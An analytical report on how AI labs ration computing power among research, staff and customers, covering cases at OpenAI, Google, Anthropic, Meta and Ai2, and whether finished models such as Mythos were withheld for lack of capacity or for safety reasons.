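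The independent evaluation group METR examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and it means that labs may be least willing to release their most useful figures on internal AI use.

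### Meta and Apple

Companies that buy tokens from the labs also have employees who use a lot of them. Meta's 85,000 employees reportedly used about 60 trillion tokens in a month, or roughly 700 million each. That averages 23 million tokens a second, about 2% of the 1.2 billion a second that Google said it was processing.

Epoch AI drew on reports about Meta and Apple to estimate that the world's 14 million software engineers might want 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. At Meta's rate per employee, 14 million people would use about 3.8 billion tokens a second, but this matches the top of Epoch's range only if nearly all of Meta's tokens were output. Epoch considers 25,000 prompt tokens for every 1,000 answer tokens typical of coding agents. With that mix, the total includes only about 150 million output tokens a second, slightly below the bottom of the range. Engineers probably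 use more than Meta's average employee, which raises the estimate. Even so, the lower part of Epoch's range looks more realistic as a starting point, and a general shortage would then arrive later.

Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day, or $75,000 over 250 working days. That maximum is half the rate at which OpenAI's median researcher used compute in August and an eighth of the October rate. The gap is smaller when measured by what each company actually pays, because Apple pays a supplier's price for outside models, while OpenAI might produce $600 worth of tokens for $360 or less.

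Staff respond differently to a budget in dollars than to one in tokens. A dollar budget gives engineers a reason to use a cheap model for easy tasks and save the flagship for hard ones. A token budget doesn't, because tokens count the same whichever model is used. It does encourage shorter prompts, which is useful when agents keep rereading long files.

### Google's cap on Meta

The Financial Times reported on 28 June 2026 that Google had capped Meta's use of Gemini models because it didn't have enough computing capacity to meet Meta's demand (cited in Constantin, 2026, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*). The limits affected several of Google's clients, but hit Meta particularly hard.

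Meta had been using Gemini to automate safety work, such as removing harmful content and scams, because it performed better than Meta's own Llama models. *Google Limits Meta's Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges* (Curry, 2026) reports that Google's cap on its access delayed some of Meta's projects and added to concerns about cost. Meta told staff to use tokens more efficiently, according to three people the Financial Times described as familiar with the matter. It was also moving more work to Muse Spark, its own newer model, to depend less on outside suppliers. Google and Meta declined to comment.

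Meta was short of Gemini tokens even though it owns one of the largest collections of AI chips in the world. It couldn't run Gemini on those chips because Google doesn't share the model's parameters. A company can therefore have plenty of compute and still be short of tokens from the model its projects depend on. Muse Spark let Meta use its own hardware instead, provided the model was good enough for the job.

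Google was also short of compute and had agreed to buy capacity from SpaceX. Capping the usage of a customer as large as Meta presumably cost Google revenue, which suggests that it either had commitments it couldn't break or expected to gain more by using the same chips elsewhere. The case doesn't show that Google gave its own staff priority, since the capacity Meta wanted could equally have gone to other customers.

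Meta's request that staff save tokens was a fairly mild form of rationing, because it left each team to judge which uses were wasteful. The company also kept buying from outside. Liberty cites an August New York Times report that Meta was spending billions of dollars a year on Claude.

### Using a model before its release

The labs can use their models before outsiders can, an advantage that Meta and Apple can't buy from them. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote in September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. The team had become so much more productive that it brought some plans forward by six months and would release the results at OpenAI's developer conference that autumn instead of in mid-2027.

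Sottiaux runs a product built on Astra and was writing just as it went on sale, so the post also served as advertising. The six-month figure can't be exact, because autumn to the middle of the next year is longer than that. The claim also covers only some of the product plans, not the development of the next flagship. But if it is roughly right, it helps explain why OpenAI tolerates such heavy use. A product that arrives six months early can earn six more months of revenue, and a few such products are enough to pay for a large number of tokens.

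Staff also value the agents highly. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. For a team of ten, that implies six people with agents would be at least as useful as ten without, so each would have to be about 1.7 times as productive. But the trade was hypothetical, and people tend to overstate what they would give up in such cases. It is much less certain that research as a whole speeds up by anything close to that amount.

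Some internal use also frees compute. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), reported that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves customers, which cut serving costs by 20%. Other improvements raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. If serving takes half of OpenAI's compute, as it did in 2025, a 20% saving frees about a tenth of the fleet, equivalent to 170,000 H100s based on the company's chips at the end of 2025. Friar was making the case for OpenAI as a business, and it is unclear from "helped" how much of the saving the engineers would have found without the model. But even a quarter of the saving would free the equivalent of more than 40,000 H100s without the wait for a new data centre.

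A head start is worth most if a lab can use it to build the next model. OpenAI researchers said that humans came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate important insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Liberty argues that a lab's private advantage will grow if each unreleased model helps produce another before competitors catch up with the last one. Otherwise the advantage shrinks with each release, because competitors can usually buy access once a model is on sale. A lab that cut its researchers' tokens to serve more customers would gain revenue immediately but lose some of the time in which nobody else has the model.

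## How do labs decide who gets the chips?

OpenAI divides its compute in three steps. Senior leaders split it between research and products, the heads of research distribute the research share among projects, and a small team moves chips between projects as needs change. Greg Brockman, the company's president, has called the process "pain and suffering" (Goldman, 2026, *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*).

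### Three hundred projects at OpenAI

In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet every one to two months. Chen sees the allocation of compute as one way to tell the research organization, which had about 500 people at the time, what the priorities are. Some people try to get around the allocation, and Chen described them as very creative in making "backroom deals" for GPUs.

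Two people can't know 300 projects well. Ten minutes on each would take 50 hours, and a mediocre idea with a persuasive advocate may beat a better one. By June 2026 OpenAI's leaders were concentrating on fewer decisions. In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said he wanted to give large blocks of compute to three to five bets in each research group and leave managers a flexible pool for projects they believe in. He named three groups (pretraining, reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training), so the leaders would have roughly 9 to 15 bets to judge. This is probably an improvement because managers know the smaller projects better, but an idea that fits none of the groups has no obvious manager to give it compute.

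Some OpenAI researchers had been complaining for months about how the company allocated computing power. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times article published in The Irish Times, drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. Researchers at OpenAI apply to executives for computing "credits". According to several people close to the company, executives often refused requests from researchers who didn't work on language models, or granted too little to test their ideas. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E also felt short of resources.

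Chen rejected this picture. He said that long-term, foundational research still took most of OpenAI's compute and included hundreds of projects researchers had proposed themselves. Both accounts could be true if most of that research concerns language models. His claim also fits Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, was one of the researchers who left. He wanted to study continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. But Pachocki also disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing language-model architecture was more promising. The shortage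 forced a choice between the two approaches, and outsiders cannot tell whether Pachocki chose badly.

Central control can also protect an unpopular idea. Chen recalls that when OpenAI began working on reasoning, colleagues asked why the company should invest in something new when pretraining and post-training were going so well. The project went ahead because Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and former chief scientist, were convinced it would work.

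### The closure of Sora

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app, six months after its launch, along with the version for outside developers. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using significant compute. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, a clip takes minutes to generate and needs much more processing than text or a picture, and people could make about five ten-second clips a day for free.

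OpenAI gave compute as a reason for closing Sora. In a statement quoted in TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*, the company mentioned growing demand for compute and said that the research team would go on to simulate the physical world for robotics. According to press reports quoted by Parekh in *OpenAI trims AI Applications down to 'AGI' basics*, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the closure would free compute to run OpenAI's next model, code-named "Spud".

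OpenAI had other reasons to close Sora. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership*, the app had fallen from first place among free apps in October to 126th. Fortune's *AI plot twist* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have wanted better accounts before a share listing, or fewer legal and reputational risks from deepfakes and copied characters. The drop in rank also makes it harder to judge how much computing power the closure saved. If fewer people were using Sora, it was less valuable to OpenAI, but closing it also freed fewer chips.

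OpenAI cut other consumer products at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that the company dropped support for video generation in ChatGPT and stopped trying to process shoppers' purchases. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had told staff a week earlier to pause "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users. Processing purchases presumably takes few chips, so a compute shortage can't explain all of these cuts. It is a better explanation for cutting Sora, which used a lot of compute and seems to have earned little.

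Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has said that the company also passes up opportunities because it lacks the compute. This is difficult to check because abandoned plans leave less evidence than a closed app. The claim is also useful to OpenAI, which needs investors to pay for more data centres.

### Credits at Google Brain

Google Brain, which was one of Google's two AI labs, once gave each researcher credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where prices rose and fell with demand. *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried by The Star, describes how some researchers pooled their credits or used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Anna Goldie, a former Google researcher, remembered this as a good way for colleagues to bond and get something done.

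The market gave researchers a reason to delay work that could wait until chips were cheaper. It worked less well for very large projects, because buying enough chips meant persuading many people to give up their credits. A former engineering chief at OpenAI, who later worked at Google, argued that OpenAI had gained an advantage by betting everything on one project while everyone at Google had a quota. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief AI scientist, said he would "somewhat agree" when the hosts raised this argument in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*. Dean had written a one-page memo calling it stupid to fragment Google's resources. Brain, other researchers at Google and the London lab DeepMind were all building separate models, which divided their best people as well as their compute. The memo led to Gemini, Google's main family of models.

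Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023 and gave Gemini priority. Individual researchers still share a pool of compute, but it shrinks whenever Google trains a large model. According to Andrew Dai, a former researcher in Google's AI lab, a large training run in 2024 led the company to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. Dai is the report's only named source for the pause, and he did not say how many projects it affected.

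Researchers adapted to the new priorities. Dai said those who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said that at the top labs generally, some people work on language models because it brings them compute and promotion, even though their real interests are elsewhere. Leaders then struggle to learn which other ideas are worth funding, because people stop proposing them.

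Dai got his own idea from a board game in the summer of 2025, when he photographed the board and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor its rivals could tell. He concluded that he would never get enough compute at Google to work on the problem, so he left and founded Elorian to work on it. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, was also dissatisfied, even though Gemini had priority. He thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, and left in 2024 to cofound ReflectionAI.

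Most of the critics whom Bloomberg named now run or work for startups that compete with Google for staff, and stories about bureaucracy at Google help them recruit. Their accounts agree, though, and Google could easily dispute Goldie's claim that it offered her more compute to stay if that were false. She left anyway and cofounded Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $335 million and obtained about as much compute as Google had offered. Some of the research that Google turned down therefore continued elsewhere, at least where investors would fund it.

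### Google's sales to its rivals

Google was selling chips to other labs while its own researchers waited for them. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* reports that one agreement with Anthropic covers five gigawatts of TPU capacity over five years, more than three times Anthropic's total capacity at the end of 2025. A separate agreement through Broadcom adds 3.5 gigawatts from 2027. Meta also signed a contract for TPUs.

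People at Google told Bloomberg that researchers sometimes feel they are losing compute to paying customers. The search and cloud businesses want the same chips, Google's TPUs. Oren Etzioni, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington, thought a speculative project would struggle to compete for them with a customer who brings in revenue.

Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute to its top priorities, balancing the needs of customers and users with long-term research. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, has said that leaders make sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build frontier models. He also acknowledged that the company was short of compute in the near term. None of this contradicts the researchers, because a lab can give Gemini everything it needs and still leave very little for people working on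 something else.

In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) make the harsher argument that Google's cloud business had won a long fight with Gemini over compute, and that Google had sold TPUs on long contracts with no way to get them back. They estimate that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, which also rents hundreds of thousands more. They think Meta and SpaceX handle spare capacity better, by renting it out on terms that let them reclaim it for research.

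The article also put the odds of Google returning to the frontier at zero. That forecast failed within three months, when the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its overall index in October. Google evidently kept enough compute to train a leading model, though the sales may have left its researchers with less. Some of the chips might not exist without the sales, since large orders help pay for production and new sites. But as long as factories can't make more TPUs, each one that goes to Anthropic leaves fewer for Google's researchers.

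Nvidia's researchers have the same problem. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads its applied deep learning research, told Goldman that his team's main complaint is that it wants more GPUs. When he asks for them, the chief executive, Jensen Huang, tells him they are already sold. Catanzaro has had more success getting GPUs since colleagues came to see his Nemotron models as important to Nvidia's business. He also says the shortage pushed his team to make those models efficient.

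### Anthropic's minimum for research

Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development before it divides the rest. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, said in the Sozai transcript that the company will not go below this minimum, even if that makes it harder to serve customers. He didn't give the amount. For the rest, each team explains what it would do with more compute, and they discuss the likely return on each use. The episode description for Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026) mentions daily meetings to divide compute between model development, staff and customers.

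Rao calls these discussions collaborative and says there are no fights. He would be unlikely to describe them otherwise in public, and no group of former employees has given a rival account like the ones from OpenAI and Google. Research is at a disadvantage in these discussions because its return is hard to estimate, which is presumably why Anthropic guarantees model development a minimum amount of compute.

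Staff use seems to have no such protection, but Anthropic defends it anyway. Rao said that the compute employees use could serve "billions of dollars" of revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $30 billion at the time, and customers used less than a third of its compute in the first half of 2026, so each billion dollars of revenue took roughly 1% of its total compute. If "billions" means two to nine billion, staff were using about 2% to 10% of the total. Anthropic also estimated that AI-driven work took 12% of R&D compute during a week in July, which is about 8% of total compute if R&D had two-thirds of it.

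Frequent meetings are useful only if labs can reassign chips quickly. Anthropic can run any kind of work on Amazon's, Google's or Nvidia's chips, using software that took years to build. It includes compilers, which translate programs into instructions for each chip, and a layer that assigns work across all three. Rao says Anthropic gives each generation of chip the work that suits it best. Without this software, a team could be granted more compute and then find that the only free chips were the wrong kind.

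If demand jumps while a lab is reserving a fixed minimum of chips for research, customers and staff bear the shortage. Anthropic has passed part of it on to subscribers by tightening their usage limits at peak hours, which encourages them to move long jobs to hours when chips would otherwise be idle. Judging by Rao's remarks, the research minimum probably contributed to the tighter limits, but demand was growing so fast that Anthropic might have needed them anyway.

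### Prices, rankings and reserves

Suppose a lab has 100 chips and ten researchers, each with an experiment that needs ten chips for three months. The lab also wants to train a flagship model, which would take three months on 80 chips. The table assumes that training speed is proportional to the number of chips.

| How the lab allocates chips | Flagship model | Experiments running at once |
|---|---|---|
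| Equal credits for each researcher, no pooling | not trained | 10 |
| Leaders give the flagship all it needs | 3 months on 80 chips | 2 |
| Leaders reserve 40 chips for experiments | 4 months on 60 chips | 4 |

When a lab prices its chips in credits, researchers decide how much a chip is worth to them that week, which they know better than any executive. But who gets the chips still depends on how the lab hands out the credits. Equal shares favour many small projects and leave the largest one short of chips. Google Brain could have supported a huge model through its market by giving one team most of the credits, but its leaders would then have been choosing the project themselves.

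Leaders who rank projects can see how they fit together and can free a large block of chips for one run, but they know much less about each experiment. Projects lose out on chips when they are far from the main plan, like Tworek's and Dai's, or when their value is hard to explain in a short meeting.

A lab can set a reserve by choosing a single number in advance, and the reserve protects work whose benefits are years away when a customer is offering money today. But it can also leave chips with weak projects while stronger ones wait, and it protects only the work its definition covers. A minimum like Anthropic's would not have helped the Google researchers whose projects stopped in 2024, because they lost their chips to a training run, which is also model development. Protecting them would have required a separate reserve for experiments, which delays the flagship by a month in the example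 above.

Every method also gives people reasons to misrepresent what they need. The frankest account comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where about 150 researchers share thousands of GPUs. Ai2 is much smaller than a frontier lab, but at any moment its researchers want two to three times as many GPUs as it has. Its *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from October 2026, reports that when researchers set the priority of their own jobs, eventually only jobs marked high priority ran. Some researchers also started jobs that did nothing, to keep GPUs ready for debugging.

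Ai2 then gave important projects their own GPUs, which sat idle whenever a team was between experiments. Requiring teams to keep their GPUs busy might not have helped. Ai2 cites a 2011 paper's story about a search company that gave dedicated machines only to users who could guarantee heavy use. The company soon found that users were adding infinite loops to their code to keep usage high.

Ai2 now gives out GPU time instead of GPUs. Leaders set each research effort's share in advance, managers divide it among projects and people, and the scheduler uses those shares to choose which job runs next. A team that is not ready can let others use the chips without permanently losing its share. Marking a job as urgent no longer gets it extra time, so researchers have more reason to save their budget for experiments they believe in. Chen's flexible pools at OpenAI apply a similar idea. Leaders set the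 strategy, and people closer to the work choose the experiments. Neither method helps a project that leaders give no budget.

### The 20% promised to Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to reserve computing power for Superalignment, a new team set up to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The team was to get "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that it never received anything close to this. He relied on about six people familiar with the team's work, all anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

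The team got its compute through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. Between revisions, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but according to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

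One source told Kahn that nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the compute in the final year. The differences are large. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units in July 2023 and its fleet then tripled every year. A team that kept 20 units throughout would have had 20% of the fleet at the start, 7% after a year and 2% after two. A team with five units would have had 5% at the start and less than 1% after two years. The promise covered only compute secured "to date", so keeping it would have taken a smaller share of the fleet as the fleet grew, but OpenAI reportedly didn't keep it.

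The team also depended on Sutskever, who led it with Jan Leike, to argue for it. Kahn's sources said he was the only member with enough influence to win compute. In November 2023 Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never went back to work at the company. Five sources said the team's problems with compute then got worse, though another said they had existed from the start. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI disbanded the team.

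The executives who had promised Superalignment the reserve could also refuse its requests for compute, and without an agreed calculation, the team couldn't show exactly how much it was owed. Anthropic hasn't publicly defined its minimum either, and the people who set it can presumably lower it. But that minimum is likely to last longer, because it protects the work that produces the company's next model, which its leaders want anyway. Superalignment needed a firm guarantee because its research had no product to justify the compute.

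By 2026, OpenAI was spending heavily on another kind of safety work. In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported on the cost of new checks the company had introduced after pausing some of its frontier training. A 20% overhead means that monitoring uses about a sixth of the combined compute for monitoring and the work it covers. The similarity to the 2023 figure is a coincidence, and monitoring is for today's models, while Superalignment was meant to find ways to control future ones. Monitoring also has an advantage in the competition for chips, because if OpenAI requires it for a training run, the run can't go ahead without it and no safety team has to apply for the compute.

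## Have finished models been held back for lack of compute to serve them?

A lab that has finished training a model still needs chips to run it for customers. Sam Altman has blamed a lack of chips for several late or limited launches at OpenAI. Anthropic cited the risk of cyberattacks when it withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public in April 2026. OpenAI told investors that a shortage of compute may also have contributed to Anthropic's decision.

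### Why a lab may be unable to offer its best model

Larger models generally need more compute for every token because the chips have more arithmetic to do and more parameters to read from memory. The parameters also take up memory that could have held the stored results of processing users' prompts, so each rack can serve fewer people at once. Doubling the arithmetic per token cuts a rack's maximum output by at least half.

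Suppose a new model needs k times as much compute per token as the old one, and customers move a share s of their tokens to it. If they use the same number of tokens as before, the lab needs:

serving compute = current serving compute × (1 + s(k − 1))

The table gives the result as a multiple of what the lab uses now.

| Share of tokens that move | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
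| 20% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 2 | 5 | 15 |

A lab that can't find five times as many chips may still find 20% more, so it can offer the model to a small group of customers. It can also charge more, cap each person's use, release only a smaller model trained to imitate the large one, or wait for more chips or better software. But a lab whose only problem is capacity has little reason to keep every customer waiting, because it can sell the tokens it can produce to whoever will pay most.

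### OpenAI's delays from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI was short of GPUs within months of ChatGPT's launch. Fortune (2023) reported in June that the shortage had slowed the release of planned features, made existing services less reliable and limited how much text customers could put through the models.

In late 2024, a Reddit user asked Altman why OpenAI's next models were taking so long. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO* reports that he replied that the models had become complex and that the company faced "hard decisions" about how to divide its compute among many ideas. That answer is mostly about developing models. But Altman also said the shortage would delay Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT, and that delay is closer to a shortage of compute for serving models.

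OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024 and released it that December. Kevin Weil, then the company's chief product officer, said it had still needed to improve the model, prevent impersonation and other safety problems, and scale up its compute. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the ten-month wait was due to a lack of compute.

GPT-4.5 is a much clearer case. OpenAI released it on 27 February 2025, but only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. In a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* (2025), Altman wrote that the company was "out of GPUs". He said it would add tens of thousands the following week and then open the model to Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month. TechSpot (2025) reported that OpenAI had meant to launch on both plans at once, so the shortage delayed Plus subscribers' access by about a week.

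Altman called GPT-4.5 "giant" and "expensive", and its price was consistent with that. Slashdot's *OpenAI Sam Altman Says the Company Is 'Out of GPUs'* reports that OpenAI charged outside developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Those prices were 30 and 15 times those of GPT-4o, its widely used earlier model. Price is only a rough guide to compute, because a lab that is short of chips may also charge extra to discourage use. But if GPT-4.5 needed about 15 times as much compute per token as GPT-4o, moving 5% of tokens from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 would have raised the compute OpenAI needed to serve them by about 70%.

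Altman made a broader claim in August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's release. He told journalists that OpenAI had better models, but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity". He didn't name the models, so nobody can check whether they were ready for release or how long customers waited for them. Fortune (2025) reports that he also said on that occasion that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. The claim helps OpenAI raise that money. His statement about GPT-4.5 does too, but it included a date and a rough number of GPUs, and customers could see within days whether he was right.

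### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026, after a data leak revealed the model's existence in March. It gave access only through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The programme had more than 40 outside participants, including Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to the law firm Cravath (2026). Anthropic said the model was so good at finding security weaknesses that attackers could do serious damage with it.

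OpenAI sent a memo to some of its investors the same week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have added capacity "rapidly and consistently" while Anthropic fell behind. "Compute is now a product constraint," OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted by The Edge Singapore. For its point about Mythos, OpenAI cited an inference by an outside analyst, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery, who had suggested that limited compute may have influenced Anthropic's decision to restrict the model.

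Quartz (2026) describes both companies as moving towards a share listing, so both had an interest in what investors believed. OpenAI had to defend a building programme that some critics thought too expensive. Anthropic had just reported more annualized revenue than OpenAI's estimated $25 billion, although the two companies calculate revenue differently. The safety explanation flattered Anthropic by making its model sound powerful and the company responsible. Admitting to a shortage would have worried customers who already had trouble with Anthropic's service.

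Anthropic was short of compute that spring. It had set tight usage limits and struggled to keep its services online as demand surged. By May, its reliability was a talking point across the industry, according to *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026). Some outside analysis had also suggested that Mythos was less of an advance than Anthropic had implied. The company maintained that safety was its only reason for holding the model back.

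Mythos Preview was expensive too. After using up their free credits, Glasswing members paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to WaveSpeed's *Mythos Pricing and Access* (2026). That was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic sold to the public before June. Suppose Mythos also needed five times as much compute per token (k = 5), and customers were using 30% of Anthropic's compute, which fits its filing for the first half of the year. Anthropic could then hardly have included the model in every subscription. If customers had moved all their tokens to Mythos, serving them would have taken one and a half times the company's fleet. If they had moved a tenth, serving would have risen from 30% of the fleet to 42%, with most of the increase taken from research.

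A shortage of chips explains why the launch of Mythos was small, but not why Anthropic chose the customers it did. Anthropic could have sold Mythos to any company willing to pay $125, or $250, with a cap on daily use. That would have kept demand within its capacity and earned more from each chip. Instead, it chose organizations for the software they maintain and gave them free credits to start with, while turning away others who would have paid.

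The shortage may still have made the decision easier, because a lab that can't serve many people anyway gives up less revenue by excluding most of them for safety. Anthropic's leaders could have been sincere about the danger and still have chosen differently with twice as many chips.

### General release in June

A model of this class became generally available on 9 June 2026, about two months after the announcement. Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, the generally available version, has safeguards that pass risky requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Anthropic says the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

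Both versions, Fable and Mythos, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and presumably need about the same compute to run. So capacity can't explain why Anthropic sold Fable to anyone who would pay but kept Mythos for approved users. This is strong evidence that Anthropic restricted access to the unprotected model in June for safety reasons, and it makes the company's explanation for April more believable.

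Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, said the company released Fable 5 when it did mainly because of greater confidence in the safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic also says it doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams.

New compute arrived at about the same time, though. Anthropic had agreed to rent Colossus 1 by May, so the launch date fits both explanations. Fable was also priced 60% below Mythos Preview, and better hardware can't account for a drop that large in two months. Anthropic may have used more efficient software, made the model smaller or accepted a lower margin.

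Anthropic cited a lack of capacity as soon as Fable was on sale. It included the model in paid subscriptions only until 22 June and said it would restore Fable as a standard feature "when sufficient capacity allows". The plan then changed repeatedly.

| Date in 2026 | Terms for subscribers |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Included in paid plans until 22 June, then usage credits at the developer price |
| Early July | Included again until 7 July, for up to half of weekly limits |
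| 7–19 July | Anthropic extends the offer to 12 July, then to 19 July |
| 20 July | Max and Team Premium plans include it at half of their limits; Pro and Team Standard users pay with credits |

Some of the disruption had a cause other than lack of compute. Anthropic withdrew both models for a time after launch, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 because the US government lifted export controls.

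Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) reports that the company said it staggered access to Fable because demand was unexpectedly high, and that it let more people in as capacity came online. This fits a capacity limit better than a safety concern, since nothing suggests that Pro subscribers posed more risk than Max subscribers, and anyone on either plan could use as much Fable as they would pay for.

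Anthropic gave Pro users a one-time credit of $100. A coding-agent request that reads 25,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs about 30 cents at Fable's full price, so the credit would pay for roughly 330 requests, which a busy agent could use up in a day or two.

Competition also affected who got access. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable from subscriptions because it was worried about compute. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made this plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model. Willison wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up compute. Some of the compute came from other customers, as Anthropic ended a temporary increase in usage limits on the same day it made Fable permanent. The Decoder describes this as a 33% cut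 to regular limits. Access "when capacity allows" therefore depended partly on how Anthropic chose to use its compute, and a strong rival changed that choice within weeks.

By December, Anthropic had only partly fulfilled its promise to restore Fable to subscriptions. The more expensive plans include the current version, Fable 5.2, for up to half of their weekly limits. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Pro users still pay by the token, apart from temporary launch offers, and free users get no access. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, a fifth less than before. The lower price and the extra use offered at launch suggest that capacity had become less tight. Anthropic may now be keeping the model out of the cheaper plans simply to sell the more expensive plans.

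### Launches since September 2026

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 but gave it only to selected cybersecurity defenders. Google doesn't seem to have mentioned a lack of chips, although Carbon looked at first like another model that its maker couldn't serve. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, the company planned to widen access gradually through its Fairwind Program for trusted partners, and was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of unreleased models. It promised everyone else access "as soon as possible".

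Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, after a 13-day wait (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The GPT-4.5 delay was about as short, so we can't infer the cause from the length of the wait. The price is better evidence. Carbon cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that both rates would double on 1 December. A company that couldn't meet demand for Carbon would have had little reason to sell it at half price for the first three weeks, so the initial restriction was probably about safety.

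Limited capacity may have shaped the later rollout. In its consumer products, Google offered Carbon to subscribers of AI Ultra, which starts at $100 a month, and it limits their daily use in Search. Google's chief executive had acknowledged a shortage of compute earlier in the year. But companies also reserve their best products for expensive plans when they have plenty of capacity, and a daily limit may exist only to prevent abuse.

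Google announced Genie 4, which generates simulated environments, on the same day as Carbon and put it behind a waitlist. Park (2026) mentions the waitlist in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It* but gives no reason for it. Generating a continuous moving scene probably takes a lot of compute, so the waitlist could reflect limited capacity, but it could also be part of an ordinary gradual launch.

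Chinese labs may provide a clearer case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that American restrictions on computing resources outside China could delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. These are forecasts. A lab that loses access to foreign data centres may also be unable to train the model, serve it, or both, so the GLM-5.5 delay would be comparable to the GPT-4.5 case only if Z.AI had finished the model but couldn't run it for customers.

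No leading American lab appears to have withheld a finished flagship model since September and publicly blamed a lack of chips. The labs have instead offered their best models for sale and used prices, subscription plans and usage limits to keep demand down.

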